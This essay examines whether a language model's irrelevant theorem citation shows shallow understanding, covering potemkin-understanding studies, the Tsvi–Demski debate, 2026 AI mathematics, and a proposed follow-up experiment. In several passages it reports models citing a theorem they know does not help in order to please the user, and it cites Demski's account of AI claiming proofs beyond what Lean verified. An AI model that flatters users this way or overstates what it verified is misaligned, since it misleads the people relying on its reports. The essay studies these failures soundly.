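An exam can test whether a person understands haikus without asking every possible question, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways and their mistakes are consistent. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. If models can misunderstand haikus in ways that people never do, the same questions may not rule them out, and a model can pass the exam without understanding haikus.

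The same problem weakens the inference from a bad citation to a lack of understanding. A teacher can infer a lot from one silly answer because students who give that kind of answer usually have other gaps. If models make different patterns of mistakes, a model that gives a silly citation might still have abilities that no such student would have.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task involving the concepts it had defined correctly.

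| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the yes-or-no task is twice the share of wrong answers, so a model that guesses scores 1. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length, did best on that task but tied for worst on editing.

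Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed the result to the same model in a separate query and asked whether it was an example of that concept. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about 32% of cases, and those of the reasoning model o3-mini in less than 2%.

In another test, a model answered a question correctly, wrote related questions, answered those, and then graded its own answers. One related question asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered "third cousins", but then marked that answer wrong. On average, models graded their own answers incorrectly about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also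 approve its own mistakes.

The main objection in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* is that many people memorise a definition and can't use it, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. The experiment had no human participants, so we don't know how often people who give correct definitions would fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a related worry with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The examples are persuasive, but the researchers were free to choose which ones to present, and examples can't show how often people would fail.

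The critic also suspects that the rates were doubled to make them look worse. The complaint is partly fair for the first row of the table, since many readers will take 0.55 to mean models were wrong more than half the time. But the critic halves all three rates, although according to the paper only the yes-or-no rate was doubled. The error rates for producing and editing examples were about 40%, not 20%. Even with the halved rates, the critic concludes that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

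The paper's formal definition is also too strict. It counts a model as misunderstanding a concept if the model defines it correctly but gets any other case wrong. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts a syllable doesn't understand haikus. An error rate of 40% is far too high to be explained by occasional slips, but a rate of 1% might not be, and the definition counts both as misunderstanding.

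The results show that a model can state a theorem correctly and still fail to apply it. A chatbot's correct summary of Banach's theorem therefore does not prove that it understands the theorem. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on current ones, so it is unclear how often current models fail in this way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares potemkin understanding with other evidence and calls models' understanding in use "real but uneven". One of its examples is the *reversal curse*, in which a model may be able to name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when asked about the mother. Models have no difficulty reversing facts that are in the conversation, so the problem seems to be how they store facts, not a failure to grasp that the relation works both ways.

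Something similar could happen with a theorem. A model might readily go from "Banach's theorem" to "exactly one fixed point", but not from "Ruth and Sam could agree on anything" to "then Banach's theorem doesn't apply to their opinions". Given both facts, the same model might identify the conflict immediately. Nobody has tested this for theorems, but it would be another way a model could understand T and Q and still miss what they imply together.

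### Knowing better and citing it anyway

People often say things they know don't help. A student in an oral exam may name a famous theorem in the hope of some credit, and a researcher may cite a paper because a reviewer wrote it. Both might admit to a friend that the citation was useless. Someone who sees that a theorem is irrelevant may therefore still offer it if they have another reason to.

Similar reasons may apply to models, since their training can reward giving some answer over giving none. There is some direct evidence that a model can produce the right objection and then fail to act on it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models judged definitions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made false. In some cases, a model's written reasoning contained what it needed to reject a definition,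 but the model accepted it anyway.

The paper suggests that prior confidence in a well-known definition can override a model's own analysis, so that the model notices a fault but doesn't act on it. This differs somewhat from pleasing a user, because nothing indicates that anyone wanted the definition to be correct. A model could likewise note that it has found no way to apply Banach's theorem to opinions, and still include the theorem in its answer because it is so closely tied to convergence.

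In the same test, both reasoning models accepted 78 false definitions that at least one of the simpler models rejected. Some of the definitions were false because they left something out, and the paper's explanation is that a model with wide knowledge can fill in the missing part without noting the omission. The simpler models took the definition more literally and noticed that it was incomplete. If this explanation is right, a model with wide knowledge could accept the chatbot's sentence about Banach too readily, because it could supply the missing points, distance and rule itself.

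Understanding would then be part of the cause. Much the same thing happens when an expert reads a colleague's notes and assumes they contain steps that only the expert has worked out.

### The dialogue about category theory

In July 2025, Tsvi and Demski debated how soon AI might far surpass people. They agreed that models did well on textbook category theory and badly on novel questions. Demski compared them to students who have memorised every textbook and done none of the exercises.

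He thought a second example might be related. When he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible argument with a basic logical error, which was often to assume what it was meant to prove. Newer models made the same errors in places that were harder to find.

Neither example involved an irrelevant theorem, and Demski gave no transcripts. He hadn't tried reasoning models on category theory. He thought they might do better, but he wasn't optimistic, because in his experience they still wrote bad proofs.

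The two disagreed about the cause. Demski suspected that the bad proofs came mainly from training models to do what people ask, even when they should admit uncertainty. On this view, a model can usually tell which steps are valid, but its tendency to satisfy the request overrides that ability. He thought the mistakes in category theory might have a similar cause, if models were answering too quickly in order to sound knowledgeable. Better training could then fix both problems.

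Demski considered a more basic explanation, that models can handle cases close to what they have seen but are very bad at extending ideas further. He doubted that this weakness was permanent. Larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data, and researchers in the BabyLM Challenge had trained language models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much text as a person encounters.

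Tsvi thought this missed the point, since GPT-2 was much weaker than the models they were discussing. In Tsvi's view, a trained model has "fixed, partial concepts" which it can combine in new ways, but which don't grow or change to suit a new context. The reason has to do with the text that models learn from, because mathematicians publish their results and leave out nearly all of the false starts and abandoned ideas that led to them. More training on the same kind of text would add partial concepts without giving the model the ability to rebuild them.

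Demski replied that a model that kept improving at proofs would eventually have to invent new abstractions as it reasoned, in order to understand the problem. He thought people could test this by turning his failed conversations into a benchmark. Tsvi objected that benchmarks tend to consist of short tasks with a clear measure of success, which are a poor guide to general intelligence. There is no clear measure, for example, of whether a theorem helps to explain why people agree.

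A superficially relevant citation is consistent with both Demski's and Tsvi's accounts. If Demski is right, a model might know that Banach's theorem doesn't help, but cite it because the user seems to want a theorem. If Tsvi is right, the model's understanding of the theorem might not extend far enough beyond the textbook for it to recognize that the theorem doesn't help. The dialogue didn't settle which account is right, even for category theory.

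A reader later asked Tsvi whether AI solutions to open Erdős problems had been persuasive. Tsvi answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate." Tsvi thinks that inventing a concept mathematicians find interesting is a narrower and more telling category than proving something new. If mathematicians began building theories on many concepts taken from models, Tsvi would be surprised and alarmed, but might still not consider it decisive.

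Demski has been more impressed. In 2026 he spent two months researching when people can justifiably trust an AI, using AI for the work, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. In *What comes with cheap math?*, he writes that the model had passed "some sort of tipping point", because he could now keep going and keep making progress. He couldn't say confidently that this was faster than working without it. He had also caught several large gaps between what the AI claimed to have proved and what it had verified in Lean.

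His explanation of the danger is close to the one he gave in 2025. "AI will try to do whatever you ask it to do," he writes, so it has become easier for people to fool themselves with mathematics. A person still has to judge whether the mathematics is a good model of the world, even when Lean has accepted the proofs. He doesn't mention trying the category theory discussions again.

Other mathematicians have used newer models in a similar way. Baez (2026), in *AI for mathematical research*, a discussion on a forum for category theorists, reports learning mathematics from Claude and says it seems important to keep checking its claims and asking it to explain its jargon. Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, thinks this was the year some of his exchanges with models began to help his own mathematical understanding more than they harmed it, though the benefit was still fairly small. These accounts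 describe how useful models are to people, which is related to how well models understand but isn't the same thing.

### From one model to all of them

One clear case of a model citing an irrelevant theorem, with no sign that it recognizes the mistake, would be far from enough to establish that language models understand mathematics only shallowly.

The mathematics of 2026 makes that step very hard to defend. The successes include the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the non-sofic group. *How much has discovery accelerated?* also lists the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomials can undo another, and a problem about sieves.

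In a proof of results like these, every theorem relied on must have its hypotheses satisfied and supply something that the next step needs, so naming theorems that share a few words with the problem is not enough. In the work on unit distances, a model also applied a theorem about towers of number fields to points in the plane. On Tsvi's list, this counts as finding a new instance of an idea, and it is an impressive example.

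General judgments about models have also become outdated. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". By May he had checked OpenAI's proof about unit distances and found it correct.

Litt's broader point has held up better. He described research mathematics as a skill with many dimensions, where someone can be far ahead in one and behind in another. We may therefore learn little from the proofs of 2026 about how a model answers a question such as "why do people come to agree?"

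One possible reason is that a proof provides feedback. If a model uses an irrelevant theorem in a proof, a step will eventually fail, and the model can drop the theorem and try another. An answer about people arguing has no proof steps that could expose the mistake. A model could therefore be very good at discovering that a theorem doesn't work by trying it, but quite bad at telling in advance. Mathematicians also learn by trying, but they become good at guessing which theorems are worth trying.

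Tsvi could reply that none of this shows a model inventing a concept. The proof about primitive sets is perhaps a partial answer. Terence Tao thought it revealed a closer connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes than anyone had made explicit before, and that this contribution went well beyond the original problem. Finding a new connection between existing concepts is a large part of what people mean by understanding mathematics, even though the connection isn't a new concept. Tao also said the paper revealed the connection "inadvertently", and it took mathematicians to recognise its importance.

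The success of these proofs doesn't show how models produce them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) acknowledges that putting "reasoning" in quotation marks may now seem churlish, but describes the science as "far from settled". On an account of understanding based on abilities, a model that can reliably tell where a theorem applies has that part of deep understanding, regardless of how it does so.

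At most, a bad citation might show that a particular model, working in a particular way, had a shallow understanding of one theorem or one question. This shouldn't be surprising, since a person can understand topology well and still have a poor understanding of arguments.

### Asking the same model afterwards

Three explanations of a bad citation remain. The model may lack some knowledge about the theorem T or the question Q, it may have the knowledge but not check the citation, or it may know that T doesn't help and cite it to please the user. A bad citation shows a lack of understanding only in the first case. A model that didn't check could have understood T and Q without noticing that T was irrelevant, and one that was trying to please could have noticed and cited T anyway.

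A simple experiment could begin to separate them. A researcher asks a model an open-ended question, and it cites a theorem that experts agree does not bear on the question. The researcher then gives the same model the question and the theorem in a new conversation and asks whether the theorem helps. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly had each model judge its own examples.

If the model lacks the knowledge, it should also do badly when asked whether the theorem helps. If it correctly says that the theorem doesn't help, and gives a good reason, it had the knowledge available. But this wouldn't show whether the model originally failed to check the theorem's relevance or was trying to please the user, because both explanations predict a correct answer here. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to repeat the original question with some changes.

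One change is to have the model write out, before it answers, how each theorem it is considering corresponds to the question, without telling it to leave any out. Another is to tell it that an answer with no theorems is welcome. The table gives the result to expect if each explanation is the only cause.

| Explanation | Asked later whether T helps | Writes out the correspondence first | Learns that no theorem is needed |
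|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Says yes, or says no for a bad reason | Invents a correspondence and keeps T | Keeps T |
| Missing checking | Says no for a good reason | Finds the fault and drops T | Keeps T |
| Tendency to please | Says no for a good reason, if the wording is neutral | Finds the fault and keeps T | Drops T |

The last column depends on the model believing that the theorem helps. A model that believes this, through ignorance or carelessness, has no reason to omit the theorem just because it is allowed to. Real results will be messier, since a model can be both careless and eager to please.

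The researcher should also include theorems that do bear on the questions. Asking "does this help?" hints that the theorem might not, so a model could seem perceptive just by saying no. Suppose a model says no to 90 of 100 irrelevant theorems. If it also says no to 85 of 100 relevant ones, its answers barely depend on whether a theorem is relevant. If it says no to only 10 of the relevant ones, it can tell relevant theorems from irrelevant ones.

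The researcher could ask some versions of the later question neutrally, some hopefully ("I was delighted to learn that Banach's theorem explains this. Does it?") and some doubtfully. If the model's answers follow the tone, they are still matching what the user seems to want, and a "no" to a doubtful user doesn't show that the model had recognised the theorem as irrelevant. The later question also belongs in a new conversation, because in the old one the model might defend its earlier answer or abandon it at the first sign of disapproval.

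Experts would have to judge the model's reasons as well as its verdicts, because a model can guess correctly and then make up an explanation. A good reason for rejecting Banach's theorem would be specific, such as that Ruth and Sam could agree on any opinion.

The later question also makes the model's task easier. It puts the theorem and the question side by side, and models with the reversal curse do much better when the relevant facts are in the prompt. A correct "no" would show that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed to it, but not that it could have found the problem unaided. On Hills's account, recognising the problem when prompted would count as some understanding, but it would not help a reader who didn't know to ask.

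The best reply to the question about Banach's theorem would explain where the theorem applies and how little it adds there, rather than answer yes or no. If a model gave that reply, it would be hard to call its understanding shallow, even if it had first cited the theorem without this explanation.
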